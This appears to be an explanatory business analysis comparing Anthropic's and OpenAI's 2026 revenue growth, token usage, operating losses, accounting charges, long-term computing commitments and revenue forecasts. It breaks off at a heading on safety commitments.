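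An investor with $50 million in OpenAI since 2018–19 has an obvious reason to prefer a measure on which OpenAI might be ahead, but the argument is plausible. A company can raise its share of revenue for a while by charging high prices, but lose customers later. Semafor also considers revenue and profit poor guides to who will win in the long run, and suggests that better measures would be how many tokens each company produces a day and how many of those tokens are paid for. Neither company publishes those figures.

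Token counts are also an imperfect measure, because the same piece of work can take very different numbers of tokens. Kharazian wrote in May that a colleague at Ramp had found that Anthropic's latest update would triple the tokens used by any request with an image, which would raise Anthropic's count without giving the customer anything more. Counting tokens also favours whoever sells them most cheaply. By Menlo's estimate, open models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for 19% of American businesses' use of AI in September but only 4% of their spending on models. 岳 reports that open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens, against about $0.70 for closed models such as Claude and GPT.

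The available data do not show OpenAI ahead even on tokens. Among the businesses whose token use Ramp tracks, Anthropic supplied 59.8% of all tokens in the week ending 23 October and OpenAI 37.2%, down from 40.2% four weeks earlier. OpenAI's share fell even though its tokens became cheaper than Anthropic's. Their average price dropped from $0.80 per million to $0.46 in those four weeks, while Anthropic's dropped from $0.73 to $0.61. These prices are only a rough guide, because Ramp's shares of spending and volume imply a smaller difference in late October, about 7%. Four weeks may also be too short for customers to respond to a price cut, and Khosla's argument is about years.

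OpenAI's own figures from the spring support this. In April it said businesses and developers were sending more than 15 billion tokens a minute through its programming interface (ICTbusiness' *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Monthly Users in Record Time* (2026)), or about 150 trillion a week. Anthropic's volume has to be estimated from its revenue. With annualised revenue of $30 billion, 83% of it from usage, it was charging around $480 million a week for tokens. Ramp's average price for AI tokens peaked in March at $1.15 per million, at which $480 million would buy a little over 400 trillion. Even if Anthropic's average price was twice as high, it was selling more tokens than OpenAI was through its interface.

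These figures exclude the tokens that ChatGPT produces for its own users, and Khosla's case would have to rest on those. Anthropic earned about $4.9 billion from usage in the last four weeks of October, which at $0.61 per million tokens is about 2,000 trillion tokens a week. If OpenAI sold businesses 62% as many, the ratio in Ramp's data, it would be about 760 trillion a week short. To make up the difference, ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users would each have to use some 630,000 tokens a week on average. An ordinary question and answer might take 2,000 tokens, so that is more than 300 questions a week. People who have ChatGPT write software or run long tasks use far more tokens than that, but most users are on the free version. The estimate could be off by a factor of two or three in either direction, and it leaves out what Claude's own subscribers use, which would make the gap larger.

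## Why Anthropic's sales grew faster

Coding agents are the best-supported explanation for Anthropic's growth. Its sales rose sharply shortly after it released a model that made its programming tool much better, and software engineers account for most of what businesses spend on AI. Anthropic already sold mainly to businesses, so it was well placed to benefit. Better models helped too, although scores on standard tests are a poor guide to either company's sales. Some people also think customers rewarded Anthropic for standing up to the Pentagon. There is good evidence that this increased app downloads, but very little that it increased business revenue.

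### Coding agents

Claude Code runs in a programmer's terminal or code editor. The programmer describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and Claude Code reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. OpenAI's Codex works in much the same way. Cowork, which Anthropic released in January 2026, takes the same approach to office work that doesn't involve programming.

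The number of tokens in such a job grows faster than the job itself. In the simplest design, the model rereads the whole record of its work at every step. If each step adds *d* tokens to the record, a job of *n* steps makes the model read

*d* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens

If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the model rereads all the earlier steps each time, a 13-step job uses 91,000 tokens, close to SemiAnalysis's estimate of 96,000 for a typical agent job. A 100-step job uses about 5 million, while an ordinary question and answer might use 2,000. The bill rises more slowly than the token count because suppliers charge less for text the model has already processed and agents shorten their records as they go, but a long job can still cost hundreds of times as much as a chat.

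Anthropic sells most of this work by the token. Usage fees brought in 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions the other 21%. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that usage made up 80% of revenue in the first half, while The Irish Times reports 83%. If 80% is right, usage's share fell only slightly in the third quarter, to about 78%. Subscriptions brought in roughly $3.7 billion that quarter, more than in the whole first half. Some of that also came from coding, because programmers can use Claude Code on a subscription.

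The dates fit this explanation fairly well. Clark's Wall Street Journal article, as reposted by Low, links the acceleration to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Programmers spent the holidays trying it in Claude Code, and some called themselves "Claude-pilled". Growth picked up again after Cowork came out. The table gives the monthly growth implied by Anthropic's successive run rates, assuming the May figure is from mid-month.

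| Period | Annualised revenue | Growth per month | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-October to December 2025 | $7 billion to $9 billion | 10% | Opus 4.5 |
| January to 12 February 2026 | $9 billion to $14 billion | 37% | Cowork |
| 12 February to early March | $14 billion to $19 billion | 56% | Pentagon dispute, at the end of the period |
| Early March to 6 April | $19 billion to $30 billion | 54% | Reaction to OpenAI's defence deal |
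| 6 April to mid-May | $30 billion to $47 billion | 42% | |
| Mid-May to July | $47 billion to $65 billion | 14% | |
| August and September | $65 billion to $71 billion | 4% | GPT-6 Astra; Opus 5.5 |
| October | $71 billion to $81 billion | 14% | |

Growth more than tripled after the new year. Part of the increase may be seasonal, since the December figure covers four weeks that include Christmas, when programmers work less. Opus 4.5 and Cowork came out within two months of each other, so the dates don't show how much each contributed.

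Claude Code's revenue alone is too small to explain the growth. Anthropic launched the tool in early 2025 and announced that December that it had passed $1 billion in annualised revenue, according to vc.ru's *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке в $1 млрд от Claude Code* (2025). By February 2026 that figure had reached $2.5 billion, according to the investment firm Inter Capital. AI Central's *Race to a Trillion* (2026) reports that this was double the January level. Claude Code therefore added about $1.25 billion, a quarter of the $5 billion increase in Anthropic's total over the same period.

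Coding as a whole brought in more than that, because other companies also run their programming tools on Claude and pay Anthropic by the token. These tools were already driving Anthropic's growth in June 2025, according to Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business*. Anthropic has not published a total for coding.

The nearest substitute is Ramp's breakdown of AI spending by department, which Kharazian introduced in November. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Their share had fallen since the summer, while customer support's had risen from 0.8% in June to 13.3%. The breakdown combines all AI suppliers, so it shows that coding accounts for most of the spending but not how much of that went to Anthropic.

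Anthropic's figures for existing customers are stronger evidence. Its net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Anthropic calculates this by taking the customers who bought something in a given quarter and dividing their spending in the same quarter a year later by their spending in the original quarter, according to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Customers from the summer of 2025 were therefore spending about nine times as much by the summer of 2026.

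The measure leaves out Anthropic's Pro and Max subscriptions. If those made up a fifth of Anthropic's $1.4 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2025, spending by the remaining customers rose from $1.1 billion to about $10 billion, or 60% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the growth therefore came from businesses that already used Claude and began using it far more, as one would expect if they moved from chats to agents.

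At Uber, for example, the share of engineers using AI coding tools rose from 32% to 84% in a matter of months, according to VentureBeat (2026), and about 70% of the code they committed came from AI. Engineers reported costs of $500 to $2,000 a month each, 25 to 100 times the price of a $20 subscription. Most of the money went to Claude Code and Cursor, a code editor from another company. By May, Uber was also testing Codex, a cheaper alternative.

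### Customers who pay

Anthropic was selling mainly to businesses long before its growth jumped in January 2026, so that strategy cannot explain the jump. In June 2025 most of its revenue came from selling models to other companies, while OpenAI had said in late 2024 that most of its revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions.

Anthropic was already growing faster than OpenAI in 2025. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), so it grew about ninefold in 2024 and twelvefold in 2025. OpenAI's revenue grew about three and a half times in 2025, from $3.7 billion to $13 billion. As a result, OpenAI's revenue fell from almost ten times Anthropic's in 2024 to less than three times in 2025. If Anthropic had outgrown OpenAI by the same ratio in 2026, its revenue for the full year would have been about 20%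 higher than OpenAI's.

On those figures, the existing trend only had to continue for Anthropic to overtake OpenAI in 2026. But twelvefold growth is much harder from $4.59 billion than from $386 million, and Anthropic could not have kept it up without a large new source of demand, most likely coding agents.

The type of customer made a large difference to OpenAI's growth. Friar, its finance chief, said in November that business revenue had doubled in the third quarter while consumer revenue had risen 20%, and that each now made up half of the total, according to *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026). If each was half of $10 billion, OpenAI must have earned about $2.5 billion from businesses and $4.2 billion from consumers in the second quarter. Those add up to $6.7 billion, the same total as in press reports.

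In the second quarter, OpenAI got more than 60% of its revenue from the slower-growing part of its business. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in roughly $13 billion from usage fees alone, while OpenAI took in $5 billion from everything it sold to businesses. The two companies count cloud sales differently, which exaggerates the gap but cannot account for most of it.

Usage billing also doesn't cap what a satisfied business can spend. Customers spending at least $100,000 a year brought Anthropic $12 billion in the first half of 2026, or 74% of its revenue (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO*, 2026). The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue over nine months (Fried, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, 2026). One investor in Anthropic described an "extreme power law" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's giant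 IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*). A few companies do most of the spending, and within those companies a few heavy users, nearly all software engineers, account for most of it.

Friar also said Anthropic did better with businesses partly because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had kept OpenAI from selling through other cloud companies. She saw from Anthropic's success how much such sales could bring in. As OpenAI's finance chief, she had an interest in blaming an old contract for weak sales, but the restriction was real. OpenAI gained wider access to Amazon's customers only in late April 2026, when Anthropic was already ahead.

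### The dispute with the Pentagon

Early in 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to allow Claude's use in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and OpenAI offered its own models instead.

US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% around the time Claude briefly led US app downloads at the beginning of March. Sensor Tower linked the rise to anger at OpenAI's defence deal. The rise does not show how many paying customers OpenAI lost, because deleting the app does not cancel a subscription.

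New consumers could not have produced the rise in Anthropic's revenue that followed. Its annualised revenue grew by $11 billion between early March and 6 April. Growth of that size would require 46 million new subscribers at $20 a month, more than the roughly 40 million customers of all kinds that Anthropic disclosed at its IPO.

A larger effect would have to come from businesses. Kharazian raised this possibility in March, noting that Codex did similar work for less money and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone who wanted Claude. VentureBeat quotes Kharazian as suggesting that the choice of model was becoming "a signal of identity as much as a choice of technology". This was a conjecture, without any evidence from the buyers themselves.

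The timing gives little support to the idea that businesses switched to Claude in large numbers out of sympathy after the dispute. That should have sped up growth, but Anthropic's annualised revenue grew at 56% a month in the three weeks before early March and 54% a month afterwards. Annualised revenue is calculated from the previous 28 days of sales, so the early March figure includes very few sales from after the dispute.

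Ramp's data are consistent with a small effect. Under its old method, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose from 19.5% in January to 24.4% in February and 30.6% in March. (AI Central, which gives the last two figures, calls them shares of spending, but they match Ramp's figures for adoption.) The March gain was only 1.3 points larger than the February gain, a difference of about 650 businesses in a sample of 50,000. By February, Anthropic was already winning about 70% of first-time buyers who chose between it and OpenAI, according to VentureBeat.

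### Model quality

Anthropic's customers move to new models quickly. According to OnlyCFO, more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue came from models it had released in the previous six months. A good release can therefore raise sales within weeks, while a poor one may lead customers to try a competitor.

Anthropic's models did better than OpenAI's in several programming comparisons. In mid-2026 Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of practical software problems, against 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to PitchBook. In November Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI's leading model, released in October, did worse on MirrorCode, a test of long programming tasks, than the best model Anthropic had offered in July. Investors in both companies told the newspaper that tasks lasting hours or days would become increasingly important, because businesses were giving simpler work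 to cheaper models.

Yet these leads did not protect Anthropic's sales. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, users disliked Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But Opus 4.8 had led SWE-bench Pro by more than ten points. Anthropic also kept its lead on MirrorCode through the third quarter, when OpenAI doubled its business revenue. Either the tests don't measure something that customers care about, or price and convenience outweigh the difference. Aaron Levie, who runs the cloud-storage company Box and works with both suppliers, thinks good products and good salesmanship could matter more than having the best model.

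OpenAI had advantages too. Codex was arguably better than Claude Code on some benchmarks in the spring, according to Kharazian. OpenAI also competes in images and voice, while Anthropic has concentrated on writing code and operating other software.

The link between model quality and sales is clearest in each company's releases over time. Anthropic's growth sped up sharply after Opus 4.5 and slowed during the run of models that users disliked. It recovered to 14% in October, after Opus 5.5 came out in September. Thezvi had predicted that recovery, reasoning that Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available.

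### OpenAI's recovery in the autumn

OpenAI's business revenue rose from about $2.5 billion in the second quarter to $5 billion in the third. Anthropic still added more, $5.4 billion in total, but for the first time in a year it was not growing much faster than OpenAI. Friar attributed OpenAI's growth to its coding and cybersecurity products and Dots, its agents for businesses. Sales to small and medium-sized companies grew more in that quarter than in the previous six combined.

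*曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026) reports that OpenAI had moved resources into Codex and dropped projects such as its video app, and that demand for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra raised its sales to developers. OpenAI also cut prices to gain market share, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. Hindustan Times describes the discounts as an attempt to undercut Anthropic.

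GPT-6 Astra came out on 4 September and was on sale for only 27 of the third quarter's 92 days, though it gets much of the credit in press accounts. Two cheaper models came too late to contribute much to third-quarter sales. GPT-6.1 Sol, which matched Astra on complex software tasks at about a fifth of the cost in OpenAI's own tests, came out on the last day of the quarter. GPT-6.1 Terra, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) describes as half the price of two other OpenAI models, followed in October.

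Astra probably helped push OpenAI's annualised revenue to almost $50 billion by the end of September. Axios had already put it at $40 billion earlier that month, up from an average of $27 billion in the second quarter, so Codex, GPT-5.6 and discounts on older models probably produced a good part of the recovery.

Price competition affected Anthropic too. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. With the same usage but without the lower prices and discounts, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%, so they explain very little of the drop from 144% growth the quarter before.

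*Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) reports that Anthropic also deliberately gave up some revenue in August by cutting off customers who broke its rules, who brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue between January and September. Some outside experts think much of their use was distillation, in which a competitor sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. At 6%, these customers' payments came to about $2 billion. If they made up 7% of sales at the end of July, sales to Anthropic's other customers grew by about 8% a month in August and September, twice the rate in the table.

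A government order may have cost Anthropic more sales. According to an executive in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026), officials told the company during the summer to block foreign nationals from its top models, and it could comply in time only by switching the models off for everyone. Nobody has published an estimate of the lost sales. Anthropic also had too little computing power to meet demand, which may explain part of its slowdown.

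OpenAI's recovery stalled in the fourth quarter, when GPT-6.2 disappointed customers. Ramp's customers nevertheless increased their token spending slightly faster at OpenAI than at Anthropic in October. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 14% growth that month unless its new sales came from companies outside Ramp's sample. Kharazian now expects a third competitor. SpaceX's AI business had 6.3% of Ramp's customers in October, up 2.2 points in a month, and was attracting them with a coding tool.

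## Losses, computing commitments and falling prices

By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was also in better financial health than OpenAI. It was close to breaking even, while OpenAI's losses were larger than its revenue. But both companies had signed computing contracts worth many times their annual sales, and most of their customers could leave at short notice.

### Anthropic's operating results

Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026, followed by an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Financial Express reports a loss of $1.26 billion for the first nine months, so the first-quarter loss must have been about $1.7 billion. In 2025 Anthropic lost $8.06 billion on less than a seventh of the sales.

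Anthropic gave two reasons for the third-quarter loss. The first was $5 billion of computing power bought under short-term contracts. The company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), but customers wanted more than it had booked. Capacity bought at short notice costs considerably more. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing that quarter, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), so about half of its spending was at these higher prices. Paying 12% less for the short-term capacity would have eliminated the $567 million loss.

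The second reason was the $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable gifts. Without it, the quarter would have shown an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

The short-term contracts are the more worrying of the two, because Anthropic expects to use more of them in the near future. They also interrupted a rise in the revenue Anthropic earned for each dollar it spent on computing. That figure went from roughly $0.67 in the third quarter of 2025 to about $1.83 in the first half of 2026, then fell to about $1.71 in the third quarter. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, thought the company might make a profit for another quarter or two and then slip back into losses.

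### The $104 billion net loss

Many reports gave a far larger loss. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), for example, reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year. Of that, $94.3 billion was an accounting charge that arose because Anthropic had become more valuable.

The charge comes mainly from convertible notes, which are loans that the company repays in shares. Suppose an investor lends Anthropic $100 on a note that converts at $5 a share, close to one of the old prices at which some investors received shares in the May round. Anthropic then owes the investor 20 shares:

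| Date (2026) | Price per share | Value of the 20 shares Anthropic owes |
|---|---|---|
| February | $25.91 | $518 |
| May | $58.90 | $1,178 |
| 30 September | $71.43 | $1,429 |

Between February and September the debt grows by $911. Anthropic has to record that increase as a loss, because it owes more and has received nothing in return. No cash leaves the company. When the note converts, the debt disappears and the investor holds 20 shares.

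Anthropic's quarterly net losses followed its valuation, at $14.4 billion in the first quarter, $66.3 billion in the second, when the May round more than doubled the share price, and $23.3 billion in the third. The operating loss accounts for only $1.26 billion of the nine-month total. Subtracting that and the $94.3 billion leaves about $8.5 billion, presumably for other financing costs and taxes.

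Thezvi calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half and still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had ever raised.

The charge reflects a real cost to the other shareholders, who own a smaller part of the company once the notes convert. But an investor who already counts the new shares when valuing Anthropic would count that cost twice by also subtracting the $94.3 billion.

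### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI's operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to Jin, who compares it with Anthropic's $567 million. The two figures are not comparable because OpenAI's is an "adjusted" loss, which excludes the shares it gives employees as pay, while Anthropic's includes them.

Anthropic also publishes an adjusted profit, which was $2.5 billion in the third quarter. It excludes about $3.1 billion of costs. Two-thirds of that is probably the donation charge, and most of the rest is probably share-based pay.

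| Period | Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Operating result | −$3.0 billion | −$8.7 billion |
| 2025 | Operating result | −$8.1 billion | About −$21 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Adjusted operating result | $2.2 billion (19% of revenue) | −$10.1 billion (−150%) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Adjusted operating result | $2.5 billion (15%) | −$10.9 billion (−109%) |

Even the adjusted figures are only roughly comparable, because each company decides which costs to leave out. Anthropic told investors in October that its adjusted margin for the third quarter was 11%, but the figure in the filing a few weeks later was 15%. A difference of a few points hardly matters when the gap between the companies is more than $13 billion a quarter. The way they count cloud sales doesn't affect the comparison either, because it doesn't change profit.

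Ed Zitron's newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, obtained OpenAI's audited accounts for 2024 and 2025. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* puts the company's 2025 net loss at about $38.5 billion. OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13 billion, so its operating loss was about $21 billion, or $1.60 for every dollar of sales. Anthropic was less efficient that year, losing $1.76 per dollar of sales.

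The companies' finances then diverged in 2026. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic spent about 94 cents for each additional dollar of revenue, on the adjusted measure, and OpenAI spent about $1.24. OpenAI used to spend $2.50 for every dollar it earned, so its margin is improving, but its losses in dollars will keep growing until it spends less than a dollar for each additional dollar of revenue. A likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI pays for the computing used by ChatGPT's many free users.

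### How much computing each has promised to buy

Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November lists about $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year to 30 September 2027, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The rest runs as far as 2045.

Earlier press reports gave a different total and disagreed about when it was due. Reuters had seen a draft with $518 billion of commitments, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* said Anthropic planned to spend this "in the coming year". Mint's *Anthropic says it is profitable* spread the same sum over a decade. The prospectus shows that Mint was much closer. Spending $518 billion in one year would have taken about ten times Anthropic's revenue for 2026.

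According to the filing, Anthropic is committed to paying $380.9 billion over the three and a quarter years after September 2027, an average of about $117 billion a year. Its computing costs in the third quarter of 2026 were equivalent to $40 billion a year, so existing contracts alone would nearly triple them. The total excludes deals without a fixed price, under which Anthropic expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on Google's chips and more than $20 billion with the chip maker AMD.

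OpenAI has no prospectus, so its total has to come from suppliers' filings and company announcements. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts both companies' signed computing contracts by the same method and finds $730.4 billion for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. Its figure for Anthropic is lower than the one in the prospectus mainly because it leaves out data-centre leases, since a tenant may resell leased space as computing power and the same money would then be counted twice. In September, Parekh's *Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race* (2026) gave totals that were much further apart, so Anthropic seems to have signed most of the recent contracts.

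| Supplier | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | | $300 billion |
| Microsoft | $47 billion to $49 billion | $250 billion |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | $138 billion |
| Broadcom | $161 billion | |
| Google | At least $121 billion | |
| SpaceX's AI division | Up to $120.5 billion | |
| Nscale | Up to $45 billion | |
| Lambda | $41 billion | |
| CoreWeave | | Up to $22 billion |
| Cerebras | | Over $20 billion |

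The Anthropic column comes from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* (2026). The OpenAI column comes from the German site AktienCheck's *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), which warns that many of the sums are upper limits.

OpenAI's computing contracts total nearly 15 times its annualised revenue of $50 billion. Anthropic's total about 8 times its annualised revenue of $81 billion, or 10 times after subtracting the cloud companies' fees from that revenue.

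Anthropic's contracts may be harder to get out of, however. AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of them as non-cancellable, including minimum spending with Google, Amazon and Microsoft that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the computers. Anthropic can end any of those three agreements if the supplier seriously breaches it and does not fix the breach. It can also cancel parts of another $218 billion. Public documents don't show whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of its own contracts, so those might be easier to get out of than Anthropic's or just as hard.

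### Why fixed bills are dangerous

A company with minimum computing commitments can't cut its computing costs when sales fall as easily as one that pays only for what it uses. Suppose Anthropic's revenue is $100 billion in the year to September 2027 and partners take 17% of it, as in the first half of 2026. Anthropic would keep $83 billion, pay $70.7 billion for computing and have about $12 billion left for salaries and everything else. If revenue were 20% lower, it would keep $66 billion and be about $4 billion short of its computing bill alone. If that bill also fell by 20%, it would have about $10 billion left.

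At October's pace of $81 billion a year, Anthropic would fall about $3.5 billion short on the same calculation, so it has to keep growing to pay for what it has already ordered.

Anthropic can afford to fall short for a while. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, and its share sale and the private placement brought in about $105 billion before fees. Together these would cover more than three years of the near-term bill, or two years at the higher rate after 2027. Anthropic also had $14.8 billion of unused bank credit. *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (Khaleej Times, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei telling CNBC that he would like to borrow more at some point.

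OpenAI depends more on new money. In a July presentation, it projected that it would spend $278 billion more cash than it generated between 2026 and 2030, down from the $305 billion it projected in May, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI secured about $137 billion of investment in March and November, half of what it needs, and $35 billion of that is conditional.

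The risk extends to OpenAI's suppliers. Oracle's contract with OpenAI starts in 2027 and lasts about five years, but Oracle generally leases its data centres for 15 to 19 years, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI data-center race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026). If OpenAI left after five years, Oracle would have to find another tenant or pay for empty buildings for a decade. Oracle has $260 billion of leases that have not yet begun, and its credit rating is one step above junk.

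Investors reacted to this on 4 December, after the report that OpenAI had missed its revenue target. Oracle's shares fell 9.4%, and shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell 12.2%. The biggest fall was 17.7%, at the chip maker Cerebras, whose contract with OpenAI is worth almost 40 times Cerebras's 2025 revenue.

### Investors who are also suppliers

Many of the companies that sell computing to Anthropic and OpenAI also own part of them. The seven buyers in Anthropic's $26 billion private placement were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Amazon and Google each held Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the IPO price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

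Amazon has the most roles. It invests in both companies, rents computers to both and sells both companies' models to its own customers. It also gains when they become more valuable. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic investment, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. A rise in Anthropic's valuation can therefore be recorded as a profit at Amazon and a loss at Anthropic, even if neither has sold anything.

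Critics call this circular, because money that returns to the investor as sales can make demand look stronger than it is. Anthropic's suppliers have invested too little for that to explain much. The $26 billion is about 8% of what Anthropic has promised to just three of the seven buyers, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft. Customers, who paid Anthropic $33 billion in nine months, will have to cover most of the rest.

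Broadcom's arrangements carry more risk. Under a $63 billion deal from October, several banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that buys Broadcom's equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must cover the difference between the resale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount, which could cost it up to about $43 billion. The equipment may be hard to sell or lease to others. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA notes in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026) that fewer customers can use these Google-designed chips than can use Nvidia's.

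Anthropic may also cover up to $42 billion of its lease payments to Broadcom with convertible notes instead of cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, receiving about $118 of shares for every $100 owed. Weak sales would raise Anthropic's interest costs and could dilute its shareholders when its share price was likely to be low.

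OpenAI has similar ties. It has lent $1 billion to Cerebras, one of its suppliers, and holds rights to buy Cerebras shares. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, says that suppliers' guarantees in general may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

### Customers who can leave

In a newsletter published the day Ramp announced Anthropic's lead, Kharazian listed several threats to the company (Ramp, 2026). He warned that Anthropic earns more when customers use more tokens, so it has a reason to push them towards expensive models even when cheaper ones would do. Claude had also suffered from outages, usage limits and complaints about quality. Anthropic also faced cheaper competition from Codex and from services that run open models, which were among the fastest-growing suppliers on Ramp.

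The warning about outages was correct, but the result was higher costs rather than lost customers, and Anthropic's share of businesses on Ramp kept rising through October. To keep up with demand, the company bought the short-term capacity that led to its third-quarter loss and rented computers from SpaceX, whose AI division competes with it. Once all the rented capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December, it will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). This is about $37 billion a year, close to Anthropic's total computing costs at the third-quarter rate.

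Kharazian reported in November that SpaceX's AI division was the fastest-growing software company in Ramp's data, though from a small base, and expected it to put pressure on Anthropic's and OpenAI's prices. Anthropic is in effect helping to pay for this competitor's data centres.

Kharazian was right about the direction of prices. The average price of a million tokens on Ramp fell by 21% in a month. A supplier whose price falls by that much has to sell 27% more tokens to keep the same revenue (1/0.79 ≈ 1.27). In August and September, businesses used more tokens but barely spent more on them, according to Ramp Economics Lab. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by only about 4% a month in that period, which is consistent with Ramp's data. AI spending reached a new peak in October, up 1.65% from September.

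Anthropic and OpenAI have both cut prices. OpenAI said lower prices on its cheaper models had increased usage, and told investors that it might cut prices further (The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026)).

There is less evidence that customers are giving up the expensive models. The two companies' leading models accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, slightly more than the month before. That could change as AI spreads beyond programming, because cheaper, faster models are well suited to customer service, where use is growing.

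Concentrated spending makes all this more dangerous. Among businesses on Ramp, 1% account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of that 1% are technology, finance and technical-services firms with venture-capital backing. A fall in venture funding could hit many of them at once. Anthropic's accounts are somewhat more reassuring, since no customer brought in more than 10% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, whereas two had brought in nearly a quarter in 2025. But about 250 customers spent at least $10 million each over twelve months, so losing a few dozen of them would be serious.

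Contracts do little to protect AI companies' sales. Businesses that have signed or seen such contracts told Kharazian that customers have more bargaining power. The contracts rarely commit a customer to spending more than usual, and when they do, the customer gets a discount in return. Anthropic has therefore made commitments to suppliers lasting up to two decades, based on sales that many of its customers could stop within a month.

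### Revenue forecasts

The optimistic forecasts assume that usage will grow much faster than prices fall. One person who attended Anthropic's investor event in October said the company expected annualised revenue of $110 billion by the end of the year. Revenue would have to grow by about 17% in both November and December to reach that from October's $81 billion. Investors had become more cautious and cut their year-end forecasts to about $74 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). Anthropic had passed that figure by the end of October.

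Investors priced the IPO on a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue for 2028. If Anthropic stays near October's pace, its 2026 revenue will be about $54 billion, which would have to grow by about 90% a year for two years to meet that forecast. Its computing contracts will cost about $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030. Computing took 58% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Anthropic would need average revenue of about $200 billion a year to keep it at that share. If prices keep falling and revenue reaches only half of that, computing costs alone will exceed revenue.

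OpenAI's July presentation projected revenue of $350 billion in 2030, up from about $36 billion in 2026. That requires growth of 77% a year for four years, but OpenAI's annualised revenue did not grow in October and November. Even on this forecast, OpenAI would spend more on computing than it took in. Steady growth at that rate would bring in about $760 billion over the five years, while the presentation puts computing and infrastructure spending at $856 billion. OpenAI's target in February was about $600 billion, though the categories may differ slightly. Stan explains that OpenAI could raise its spending projection and still lower its projected use of cash because its partners finance much of the construction.

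## What the lead meant for safety commitments

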